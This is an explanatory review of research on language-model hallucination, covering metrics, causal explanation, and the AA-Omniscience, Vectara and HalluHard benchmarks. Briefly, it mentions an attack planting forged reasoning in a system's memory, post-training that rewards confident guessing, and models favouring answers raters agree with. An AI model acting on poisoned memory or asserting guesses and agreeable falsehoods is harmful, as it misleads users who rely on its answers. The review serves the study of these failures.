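# Hallucination research since 2025: how often language models state falsehoods, why, and what no causal account yet explains

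## What a hallucination is and what would count as explaining one

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers call a model's statement a hallucination when it is plausible but either false or unsupported by the source the model was given, such as an invented court case, a wrong date, or a figure that does not appear in the report being summarised. These statements usually read as well as correct ones, so the wording gives readers no reason to check them.

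Not everyone uses the word this way. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five large conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Other papers also use the word for faulty reasoning and even for answers that openly express doubt. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hallucination from deception. Both can produce the same false sentence, but calling it deception requires evidence of goal-directed concealment, which a false answer alone does not provide.

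### How a model produces an answer

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next given the text so far, written p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁). The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Before each pick, the software adjusts the probabilities using a setting called temperature, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model has written "The month of her birth was" and gives March 60%, May 30% and June 10%. At T = 1 the software picks March six times in ten. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and as T approaches zero the probability of March approaches 100%.

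This loop has no step that checks the birth date against a record. The sentence needs a month next, so the model will put nearly all the probability on months, whether or not the training text established which one is correct. Once the model has written "May", it continues from that word as it would from any other.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that the developers set in stages. In pretraining, they produce the base model by adjusting the parameters so that the model gives more probability to the token that came next in a huge collection of text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. It includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. The reward often comes from a second model that imitates the preferences of human raters. The parameters normally stay fixed after post-training.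 A model that answers closed-book, meaning without search or documents, has only those parameters and the user's prompt to work from.

### Two kinds of error, and the option of not answering

A factuality error contradicts facts about the world. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a model that names Jeddah instead of Riyadh as the capital of Saudi Arabia. A faithfulness error contradicts the document or prompt that the model received, or finds no support there. In their example, the prompt contains a sentence on how plastic pollution harms marine life and disrupts ocean ecosystems, the user asks what harm it does, and the model answers that it disrupts recycling efforts in cities. That answer may be true, but it is still an error because the user asked about the text, which doesn't say this. The two errors need different checks, the first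 against facts about the world and the second against the text the model received, and there is no reason to expect them to share a cause.

A model can also abstain, for example by answering "I don't know". A hedged reply ("I am not sure, but maybe 4 March") falls between abstaining and asserting. Kim and colleagues group it with abstention because it warns the reader. Of the 24 first authors of hallucination papers they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish such replies from hallucinations, and four reported doing so in their own work.

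A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often they are right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct. A well-calibrated model can still state falsehoods. If it had no information about somebody's birthday, it could spread its probability evenly over 365 days and be perfectly calibrated, but any date it stated would be wrong 364 times in 365. To avoid the error, it would have to take the separate step of declining to answer when it is uncertain. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) add in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that calibration is a property of internal probabilities, which the user does not see.

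### Counting errors

Take an invented test of 100 questions on which a model gives 60 right answers, gives 10 wrong ones and abstains 30 times. Three figures describe the result:

- Accuracy is correct answers divided by all questions: 60%.
- The wrong-answer share is wrong answers divided by all questions: 10%.
- The conditional hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by all questions that the model did not answer correctly. Here that is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

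The last figure, the conditional rate, measures how often the model asserts something false when it fails to give the right answer. It differs from the share of wrong answers among the answers given, which would be 10 out of 70, about 14%. If the same model guessed on its 30 abstentions and got 5 of them right, its accuracy would rise to 65%, its wrong-answer share to 35%, and its conditional rate to 100%. The conditional rate is 100% for any model that never abstains and makes at least one mistake. The same change is therefore an improvement when measured by accuracy and a decline when measured by either of the other two figures.

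Evaluators split long answers into single claims and check each one, because a biography of twenty claims, for example, is seldom entirely right or entirely wrong. If 5% of claims are false and the errors are independent, about 64% of such biographies contain at least one false claim. Yu and colleagues warn that rates from long and short answers are not directly comparable, because the amount of detail changes how much there is to check.

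In Müller and colleagues' review, the early benchmarks already divided along these lines. TruthfulQA (2022) tested whether models copy common human misconceptions. FActScore (2023) introduced splitting long answers into atomic facts and checking each against a knowledge base, and SimpleQA (2024) returned to short factual questions.

### Three grades of explanation

A rate measures how often a model errs but doesn't explain why. A single mistake shows most clearly what would count as an explanation. A hypothetical chemist, Ilse Varga, was born on 4 March 1931. A user asks a model for her birthday, and the model, without access to documents or search, answers 17 September 1931.

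The weakest kind of explanation points to a sign that accompanies errors. If researchers ask the model the question about Varga ten times and get six different dates, they can predict that its answer is unreliable, because scattered answers have tended to be wrong across many questions. A warning to the user on that basis would be useful. But the scatter does not produce the error, since with the temperature close to zero the model will give the same date every time, quite possibly 17 September. Real findings often have this form. Yu and colleagues cite one in which a model's final answers were less often right when its written-out reasoning contained a wrong fact. Nobody had inserted those facts, so hard questions might have caused both the wrong facts and the wrong answers.

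An intervention gets closer to an explanation. It is a deliberate change to a model's data, training, prompt or internal activity, made to see whether the errors change. Suppose developers train two copies of a model identically, except that one also receives a thousand extra pages on the lives of chemists. Asked for 100 chemists' birthdays, the copy without the extra pages gets 40 wrong and the other gets 25 wrong. If nothing else differed, and the gap persists when they repeat the training, the extra pages caused the improvement. But this is an average improvement. The model may still get Varga's birthday wrong, and it may now get some birthdays wrong that it would have got right without the pages. Yu and colleagues report such a pattern for the model Qwen3, whose reasoning mode raised the overall score but made some correct answers incorrect. Prompts and sampling settings also differed,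 so even the average gain may not be due to the reasoning mode alone.

The third grade is an account of why this answer was wrong and what would have made it right. Suppose 17 September is the birthday of a famous violinist called Varga, whom the training text mentions far more often than the chemist. Researchers run the chemist question again, replacing only the internal activity that carries the violinist's date with activity from another run. The model now answers 4 March. When they replace other activity as a control, the model still answers 17 September. Copying internal activity from one run into another is called activation patching. Together with evidence about the training text, these results would give a causal account, which is an explanation of which conditions produce the error and how altering them would change it.

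These grades follow the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply it to research on the insides of language models, and their rule is that evidence from one rung does not license claims on the next. They work it through for refusals, where a model declines a harmful request:

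- If internal activity at some layer predicts refusal, one may say that refusal is readable there. One may not say that the layer computes it.
- If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, one may say so for the prompts tested. One may not call it *the* mechanism of refusal.
- A claim about one prompt, on which the model complied and would have refused had the activity been different, needs evidence about that very run, and it does not carry over to other prompts by itself.

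*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) restates the theorem behind the rule. The three levels almost never collapse into one another, so answering a question on one level requires data from that level. The paper adds that a cause that holds across a population may not be at work in a particular case, where something else may mask it.

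Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They blame loose vocabulary more than bad findings, since verbs like "encodes" can sound causal. This was a pilot, and the result depends on how the annotators mapped such verbs to rungs. Researchers can also overstate what activation patching shows. If patching in some activity restores the right date, that activity was sufficient to restore it but may not have been necessary, since another route through the network might have done the same.

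Language models are in one respect easier to study than patients or economies, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with one thing changed. Whether the rerun is a proper counterfactual depends on what stays fixed, and Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when a rerun qualifies.

### Where a cause may lie

Causes of Varga's wrong birthday could sit in at least five places.

| Place | How it could give Varga the wrong birthday | When it acts |
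|---|---|---|
| Training data | Her date appears only once, or a web page misprints it | Before any question |
| Training objective | Pretraining favours likely continuations and has no separate penalty for false ones | Before any question |
| Post-training rewards | Raters preferred a definite date to "I don't know" | Before any question |
| Internal computation | The surname brings up the violinist's date | During the answer |
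| Prompt and sources | The user misspells the name, or attaches a page about the violinist | During the answer |

The first three are remote causes, which acted months earlier and can affect the answer only through the model's parameters. The last two are immediate causes, as is the random choice of a token. The same error can have both kinds of cause. It can be true that her date appears once in the training text and that the computation led to the violinist's date instead, and the first may be the reason for the second. An intervention at either point might have prevented the error. A good part of the disagreement over what "really" causes hallucination seems to be between compatible explanations, one about training and the other about how the model produces the answer.

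"Failure emergence" here means how an error develops, both during training and within a single answer. During training, the parameters come to hold a weak, mixed or false trace of a fact, along with a tendency to answer anyway. When a particular prompt then draws on that trace, a wrong token scores higher than the right one. Little research has followed a single error through both stages. In *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, Šekrst (2026) writes that "we still lack clear insight into why specific hallucinations emerge", and cites a 2021 paper by Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, which found no coherent, empirically validated theory in the literature up to then.

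Kim and colleagues use a simple test to narrow down the cause of an error. They ask the same question in about ten other wordings that add no hints, and also vary the instructions and the sampling settings. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, after the trick question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people get wrong even though they know it was Noah. If every variant fails and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. For example, if the model gives the correct date, 4 March, when asked "On what day was the chemist Ilse Varga born?", its parameters hold the date in usable form, and the error came from how the model retrieved it in response to the first wording. If no variant produces the date, it is probably missing from the parameters or inaccessible.

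The test can err in both directions. A model that fails on ten wordings of a question might have succeeded on an eleventh, so Kim and colleagues treat the number of confabulations as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge. The test also counts a lucky guess as a recovery, which would matter for yes-or-no questions but hardly matters for birthdays, because they are hard to guess.

### What the surveys list

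Surveys of the field mostly arrange causes by stage of development. Alansari and Luqman use six stages:

- **Data:** copied misconceptions, conflicting sources, outdated facts, and facts that appear too rarely.
- **Architecture:** attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier words, spreads too thin over long texts.
- **Pretraining:** the model learns to continue flawless text and must later continue its own, so that one slip leads to more.
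- **Fine-tuning:** rewards for definite answers even where the model's knowledge is insufficient, and for agreeing with the rater.
- **Evaluation:** scores that measure wording and miss factual errors.
- **Inference**, the stage at which the model answers users: vague prompts, random sampling, and questions that need several steps of reasoning.

Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, list ten causes, three in the data, three in training and four at inference, and give each a root, a trigger and a visible result. Müller and colleagues compare three more general explanations. The first is statistical and includes the argument of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that tests reward guessing. The second is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. The third is that human raters prefer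 answers that agree with them, though according to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback on hallucination is still debated.

Most of these items are plausible, and several rest on experiments, but the lists don't amount to a causal account. For example, Lamba and colleagues list low temperature as a cause because it locks in the most probable token even when that token is false. Alansari and Luqman instead list randomness, because it lets in improbable tokens, and they say that always taking the top token minimises the risk. They can both be right, because randomness causes the error when the model gives the true date the highest probability, and low temperature causes it when a false date has the highest probability. Explaining the error about Varga's birthday requires knowing which case applies, and neither list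 includes that information.

Another row in Lamba and colleagues' table restates the hallucination without explaining it. The row lists extrapolation beyond the training data as the root, a question from outside that data as the trigger, and confident fabrication as the result, but it doesn't explain why the model fabricates when it could abstain. Lamba and colleagues also write that causes interact and that hallucinations rarely have a single cause. This is likely true, but one cannot predict the effect of removing a cause without knowing how much each contributes. The table also includes flawed evaluation scores, which let errors go unnoticed but cause them only if developers train or select models by those scores.

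Yu and colleagues come closest to turning such a list into something testable. They state five hypotheses about models that write out their reasoning, and for each they name the decisive experiment that is still missing:

- unchecked claims pile up as the reasoning gets longer;
- rewards favour answering over abstaining;
- relevance to the question outweighs evidence;
- later steps reuse earlier errors;
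- signals of uncertainty change whether the model checks or abstains.

They say that only the reuse of errors has direct evidence, and that evidence comes from a single setting, an attack in which forged reasoning entered a system's memory and the system later used it. The attack shows that errors can be reused this way, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. The hypothesis about rewards still lacks an experiment that starts several training runs from one base model, randomly assigns them different rewards, and holds data, budget and optimisation fixed. The experiment would count both false answers and needless abstentions on the same questions.

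## AA-Omniscience: factual recall without sources

AA-Omniscience tests language models on short factual questions, which they answer without consulting sources. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched it in November 2025 and adds results as developers release new models. The test is useful for studying the causes of hallucination because it measures separately how much a model knows and how often it answers when it doesn't know. It covers only factuality errors; measuring faithfulness errors requires a test that supplies a text, such as Vectara's leaderboard.

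### Questions and grading

The original question set in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these for their economic weight (together they account for 44% of US wages) and because people already use language models there for work that depends on exact facts.

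An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions. It drew facts from official documentation and other recognised sources, turned them into questions with one short answer, such as a name, date or number, and then filtered and revised the questions. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which many cases would fit, to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question asking what day the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because the answer depends on one particular page and the question doesn't test knowledge of the subject.

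Jackson and colleagues also tested each question on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. They aimed for questions that only an expert in the field could answer. The error rates therefore apply to questions near the limit of the models' knowledge, not to everyday questions.

Before each question, the model receives an instruction to give only the answer. It is also instructed to make clear when it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, because that is better than a wrong answer. So the model had explicit permission to abstain from every question it got wrong.

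A second model then compares the answer with the reference answer and assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton:

- "24.8" is correct;
- "25" is partially correct, since it is accurate but less precise than the question demands;
- "28.0" is incorrect;
- a reply that the model isn't certain without checking a table counts as not attempted.

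Hedged replies also count as not attempted. In one of the grader's worked examples, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology, and the model replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but the reply neither gains nor loses points.

The rules treat borderline answers inconsistently. In another worked example, "1.5" is incorrect when the reference answer is software version 1.5.0, while in a third, 1.75 metres is correct for a man whose height is 1.73 metres. A few answers counted as hallucinations will therefore be merely imprecise, and a few errors will be counted as correct.

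### The score and the rate

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. The headline score, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index and now calls the Net Score, is

score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The score runs from −100, for a model that gets everything wrong, to 100. A wrong answer lowers it by as much as a right answer raises it, and an abstention leaves it unchanged, so a guess improves the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. A score of zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and a "hallucination rate", i / (p + i + a), which is the conditional hallucination rate with partial answers counted as not correct.

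A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have ranked it fourth of 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. No model at launch came close to abstaining on every question. The one that abstained most still attempted 42% of them, and the next attempted 65%.

Each model normally answers the question set once. Ten repeat runs on a sample of models gave standard deviations below 0.005, presumably on the unscaled range from −1 to 1, where 0.005 would equal half a point of the published score. Random token choice therefore explains very little of the gaps between models.

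### From 4.8 to 44 in ten months

Three models scored above zero in November 2025. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' launch post, described all the others as more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus led because it gave fewer wrong answers, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got more questions right.

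Days later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place with a score of 13. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, it answered 53% of the questions correctly, 14 points more than the previous best. Its conditional rate was 88%, the same as its predecessor Gemini 2.5 Pro, which means it still usually guessed when it lacked the answer.

Gemini 3.1 Pro changed in the opposite way. It scored 33 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page of March 2026, against 16 for Gemini 3 Pro, although their accuracy was almost the same, at 55% and 56%. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reported that the conditional rate fell by 38 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro still led in April, when Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listing showed Claude Opus 4.7 at 26 and GPT-5.5 at 20. By 5 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra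 led the *AA-Omniscience* page with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

The table lists the cases with enough published figures for the full breakdown. Values marked ≈ are calculated from rounded figures, which explains any small mismatches between columns.

| Model | Version and date | Score | Correct | Wrong | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1, Nov 2025 | 4.8 | 36% | ≈31% | 48% |
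| Grok 4 | v1, Nov 2025 | just above 0 | 39% | ≈39% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | v1, Nov 2025 | ≈−10 | 39% | ≈49% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | v1, Nov 2025 | ≈−6 | 16% | ≈22% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | v1, Nov 2025 | 13 | 53% | ≈40% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | v1, Mar 2026 | 33 | 55% | ≈22% | ≈50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1, Sept 2026 | 43 | 67% | ≈24% | ≈73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1, Nov 2026 | 46 | 68% | ≈22% | ≈69% |
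| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1, Nov 2026 | 54 | ≈59% | ≈5% | 11% |

Even within version 1, scores from different dates are not fully comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed the grading model twice. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* records that Gemini 3 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash in the first half of 2026 and that GPT-5.6 Luna took over in August. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the August change, which also affected other tests, it reported slightly higher scores on its overall index. A grader change may also explain why Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 13 to 16 between November and March. Changing the grader can raise a score by a few points, but it cannot plausibly explain a rise from 4.8 to 44.

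### Version 1.1 starts a new series

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The new version leaves out questions that no longer separated the models and the 600 questions made public in 2025. It also adds new questions and corrects ambiguous or faulty ones. Artificial Analysis warns that scores are not directly comparable with those from version 1.

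Removing easy questions would by itself lower scores, even if the models didn't change. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and abstains on 10, for a score of 46. If the testers drop 20 of the questions it got right, it has 48 right and 22 wrong out of 80, and its score falls to 32.5. Its conditional rate stays at 22 out of 32, because that calculation excludes correct answers. In practice, the new and corrected questions also affect the conditional rate. Most models scored lower on version 1.1, but Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46.

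Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page of 1 November 2026 ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46. GPT-6 Astra's 44 from September belongs to the old series, so the ten-point difference between it and Carbon's score does not measure progress. The two-point gap between second and third place is small, since Fable 5.1's score has a calculated standard error of about 1.5 points if the 3,000 questions are treated as a random draw from a larger pool.

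Fable 5.1 and Carbon reached high scores in very different ways. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, 68%, and a score of 46. The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it was wrong on 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions. It abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 10%. Its conditional rate, the share of wrong answers among the 32% of questions it didn't get right, is therefore 22 out of 32, or about 69%.

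For Carbon, the published figures are the score, 54, and the conditional rate, 11%. If A is its accuracy as a fraction, then it was wrong on 0.11 × (1 − A) of the questions, and

0.54 = A − 0.11 × (1 − A), so A = 0.65 / 1.11 ≈ 0.59

By our calculation, Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly, and it abstained or answered partially on the other 36% or so. It gave fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1, but less than a quarter as many wrong ones.

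The ranking of these two models depends on the penalty chosen for a wrong answer. With the halved penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggested, Fable 5.1 would score 57 and Carbon about 56 (calculated here). A user who can easily check answers might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, while one who passes them on unchecked has good reason to prefer Carbon.

A model can reach a low conditional rate by rarely answering, and a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. The lowest rate in the September results, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It must have abstained or given a partial answer on at least 98% of the questions it didn't get right. If it had answered 4% of all questions correctly (an invented figure), it would have been wrong on about 1% and abstained or answered partially on the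 other 95%.

### How press reports misread the rate

The "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all questions or all answers. Gemini 3 Pro got 53% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%. That 88% applies only to the remaining 47% of questions, so its errors came to about 40% of all questions.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, nevertheless reports that Carbon hallucinates 4.2% of the time. This figure also conflicts with Artificial Analysis' own page, which gave Carbon a rate of 11% and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, 4%. Voss describes 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly, which would fit Argon. Argon scored no higher than the third-place score of 46, so a 4% rate would put its accuracy at about 48% at most. Voss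 most likely attributed Argon's rate to Carbon, but Artificial Analysis may instead have revised Carbon's rate, since Voss cites an update of 7 November, six days after the page with 11%. By coincidence, 4.2% is close to the share of *all* questions that Carbon got wrong.

In the same article, Voss makes a similar claim about the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field. According to Voss, the Index used AA-Omniscience data and found that Grok 4.2, the best of 25 models, hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis listed conditional rates of 17% and 22% for versions of Grok 4.20, and the Index's number is probably the second of these. If so, the model was wrong on fewer than 22% of the questions. The share would be about 15% if, for instance, the model's accuracy were 30%. Voss also lists these figures alongside Vectara's rates for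 summaries, which measure a different kind of error in a different unit.

News outlets have also misreported the benchmark's results. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) presented Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate because it ranked first with a score of 54. But that score combines recall with restraint, and Argon had a lower conditional rate. The Decoder's article on Gemini 3 Pro defined the rate as the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts, which would be 100% for every model. It also gave GPT-5.1 an accuracy of 39% and a rate of 81%. Jackson and colleagues report those values for GPT-5. Those values would have given GPT-5.1 a score of about −10, but it was one of the three models that scored above zero.

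### Model size and general ability

Among models whose developers publish parameter counts, Jackson and colleagues found a clear association between more parameters and higher accuracy. These models come from different developers, and larger ones usually also differ in training text and age, so the association doesn't show that size itself raises accuracy. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis inferred from Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy that the model must be large, which assumes that the pattern also holds for models whose size is secret.

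Size does not predict guessing in the same way, since larger models did not consistently have lower conditional rates. Several small models, including Nvidia's nine-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano 9B V2, had better overall scores than their size would suggest. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B outscored larger variants of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, because its conditional rate was only 51%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, answered 16% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5, but had the better overall score.

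General ability is also a poor guide. Jackson and colleagues compared the scores with Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which then combined ten other tests of reasoning, coding and similar skills. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on that index but badly on AA-Omniscience, because they guessed often. Llama 3.1 405B, which scores below the leading models on most tests, was among the more reliable. The comparison has become partly circular since January 2026, when the Intelligence Index began including AA-Omniscience. In the current version, accuracy counts for 10% of the index and avoiding wrong guesses for 5%.

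A model's reliability also varies by subject. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. These rankings are limited by the questions, which are all in English and many of which come from American and British sources. GPT-5 also wrote the questions, which Jackson and colleagues admit could favour models of the same family.

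### What the scores reveal about causes

Comparing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro shows why it helps to measure recall and guessing separately. Wrong answers fell from about 40% of the questions to about 22%, while correct answers fell by only one percentage point. Most of the guesses that the newer model withheld would probably have been wrong. Missing knowledge alone therefore does not explain a large part of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, since a model with about the same knowledge made far fewer.

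This is weaker evidence than an intervention would give, because many things may have changed at once in Google's new model. The newer model may also have been able to answer more questions correctly but abstained on some of them, so that the two effects cancelled out in its accuracy.

When version 1.1 launched, the scores of 86 models on the test's public and private questions correlated at 0.991. A model's score on one set of questions therefore closely predicts its score on another set of the same kind, but it doesn't predict which questions the model will get wrong. The correlation also suggests that developers had not yet trained on the public questions to any visible extent.

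A wrong answer could also have several causes. A model that got the chemist Ilse Varga's birthday wrong might have learned no date for her and produced a plausible one. It might also have been confident in the violinist's date or in a misprint it had learned. "Guessing" would then be the wrong word, because a model that is confident in a false answer has no reason to abstain. The test records one answer per question and no probabilities, so its grades can't separate these cases. Repeating each question in other wordings, as Kim and colleagues do, would distinguish some of them. Abstentions are ambiguous too, since the model may have lacked the fact or withheld a correct answer.

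The results also don't show why models differ so much in their readiness to guess. Jackson and colleagues adopt Kalai and colleagues' argument that ordinary tests reward guessing and developers train their models accordingly, but the data don't test it. Every model received the same instruction about abstaining, so the effect of that instruction is unknown too. Some of the differences might come from how well a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, and others from how closely it follows the prompt.

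How readily a developer's models guess can change within a year. When the benchmark launched, Anthropic's models had the three lowest conditional rates, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were at 88%. In November 2026 two Google models had the lowest rates, 4% and 11%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was near 69%. The change of test version cannot explain so large a reversal, because Fable 5.1's rate was already about 73% on the old questions. To find the cause, researchers would need to compare models that have the same knowledge and differ in only one part of their post-training, which a public ranking of finished products does not allow.

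## Vectara's leaderboard and HalluHard: errors with sources and over several turns

Models answer AA-Omniscience's questions from their parameters alone. In many commercial systems, software fetches documents and passes them to the model with the user's question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Vectara, a company that sells tools for such systems, has measured since 2023 how often models misstate a document they have been given. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes this work. HalluHard, a benchmark from February 2026, tests a harder situation, in which the model holds a conversation on a specialist subject and has to cite sources for its claims.

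### Summarising a single document

On Vectara's leaderboard, the model must summarize an article in at most a fifth of its original length. The prompt tells it to use only information in the article: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model should reply with a fixed refusal sentence.

HHEM, Vectara's hallucination-detection model, then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The published rate is the share of a model's summaries that count as hallucinated.

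The test therefore counts whole summaries, and one unsupported claim can be enough to fail one.

Under the rule against outside knowledge, even a true addition can count as an error, such as a remark that Szeged is in Hungary when the article names only the city. People disagree about whether that is a hallucination, but HHEM has to classify it as one or not. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) object more generally that such tests partly measure how well a model follows the instruction to stick to the text.

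### A harder set of articles

Vectara replaced its original leaderboard, which used 1,000 articles, around November 2025. By then the top models had similar scores. The new set has 7,731 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and sport. About half are difficult. One of the difficult ones is a manual page on how a processor starts up, where one group of pins sets the order in which the device tries its start-up modes and another group is reserved. A summary that swapped the two groups would read just as smoothly as a correct one.

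Vectara tested many of the same models again and found much higher hallucination rates than before. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. For any model tested on both versions, the increase must come from changes to the test. Vectara changed both the articles and the prompt, so the new articles may not explain all of the increase.

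In the new set, the rates were higher for difficult articles and tended to rise with article length. A longer article probably gives the model more to keep track of and also allows a longer summary, with more claims that could be wrong.

Vectara excludes refusals when it calculates a model's error rate. Suppose a model would misstate 100 of 1,000 articles, but refuses 50 of those 100. Its error rate falls from 10% to 5.3% (50 of 950). Real refusals are unlikely to fall only on articles the model would misstate. Because refusals can lower the error rate, Vectara also publishes each model's answer rate, and its list of the 25 best models includes only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles.

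### When the judge makes mistakes

HHEM can miss a bad summary or flag a good one. Let h be the true share of bad summaries, s the share of bad summaries that the judge flags, and f the share of good summaries that it flags by mistake. The published rate r is then

r = s × h + f × (1 − h)

If a hypothetical judge caught 80% of bad summaries and wrongly flagged 2% of good ones, a model with a true hallucination rate of 3% would have a published rate of 2.4% + 1.9% = 4.3%, and nearly half of its flagged summaries would be fine. A model with a true rate of 6% would have a published rate of 6.7%, only about one and a half times as high, even though its true rate is double. False alarms matter this much because almost all the summaries are good, so even a small false-alarm rate wrongly flags many of them. At a true rate of 60%, the published rate would be about 49%, and nearly all of the judge's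 mistakes would be bad summaries it missed.

The judge may also make more errors on some models' summaries than on others'. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the good summaries from a model that paraphrases freely, that model would score 7.3% at the same true rate of 3%. Adding articles doesn't reduce this error. With 7,731 articles, the standard error of a 3.3% rate is about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for 1,000 articles (both calculated here), but that figure covers only the chance variation in which articles are chosen. A lead of one point could still come entirely from the judge. The ten-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro is harder to attribute to the judge, since HHEM would have to wrongly flag about one in ten of Gemini 3 Pro's good summaries and hardly any of Flash-Lite's.

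Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, which announced an earlier version of the judge, reported that this version detected hallucinations better than GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Those are old models, and beating them doesn't show how often HHEM errs on summaries by current ones. Tamber and colleagues, who worked on the leaderboard at Vectara, developed another judge because they had seen the limitations of existing detectors. Vectara sells HHEM, so it has a commercial interest in the judge's reputation.

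### HalluHard's questions and conversations

Fan and colleagues wrote HalluHard because older tests had become too easy for models that can search the web. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, GPT-5 with search already reached 95% accuracy. HalluHard has 950 opening questions, which they call seed questions:

- **Law (250):** mostly questions from an earlier study of legal research tools, plus 50 modelled on Californian bar exams.
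- **Research (250):** questions drawn from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them well known and half with only 5 to 30 citations.
- **Medicine (250):** exam-style questions on published clinical guidelines.
- **Coding (200):** requests involving Python, R, Scala or Elixir.

After the model answers, a second model plays the user and asks a natural follow-up question based on the conversation so far. It does this twice, for three turns in all. Each question includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text.

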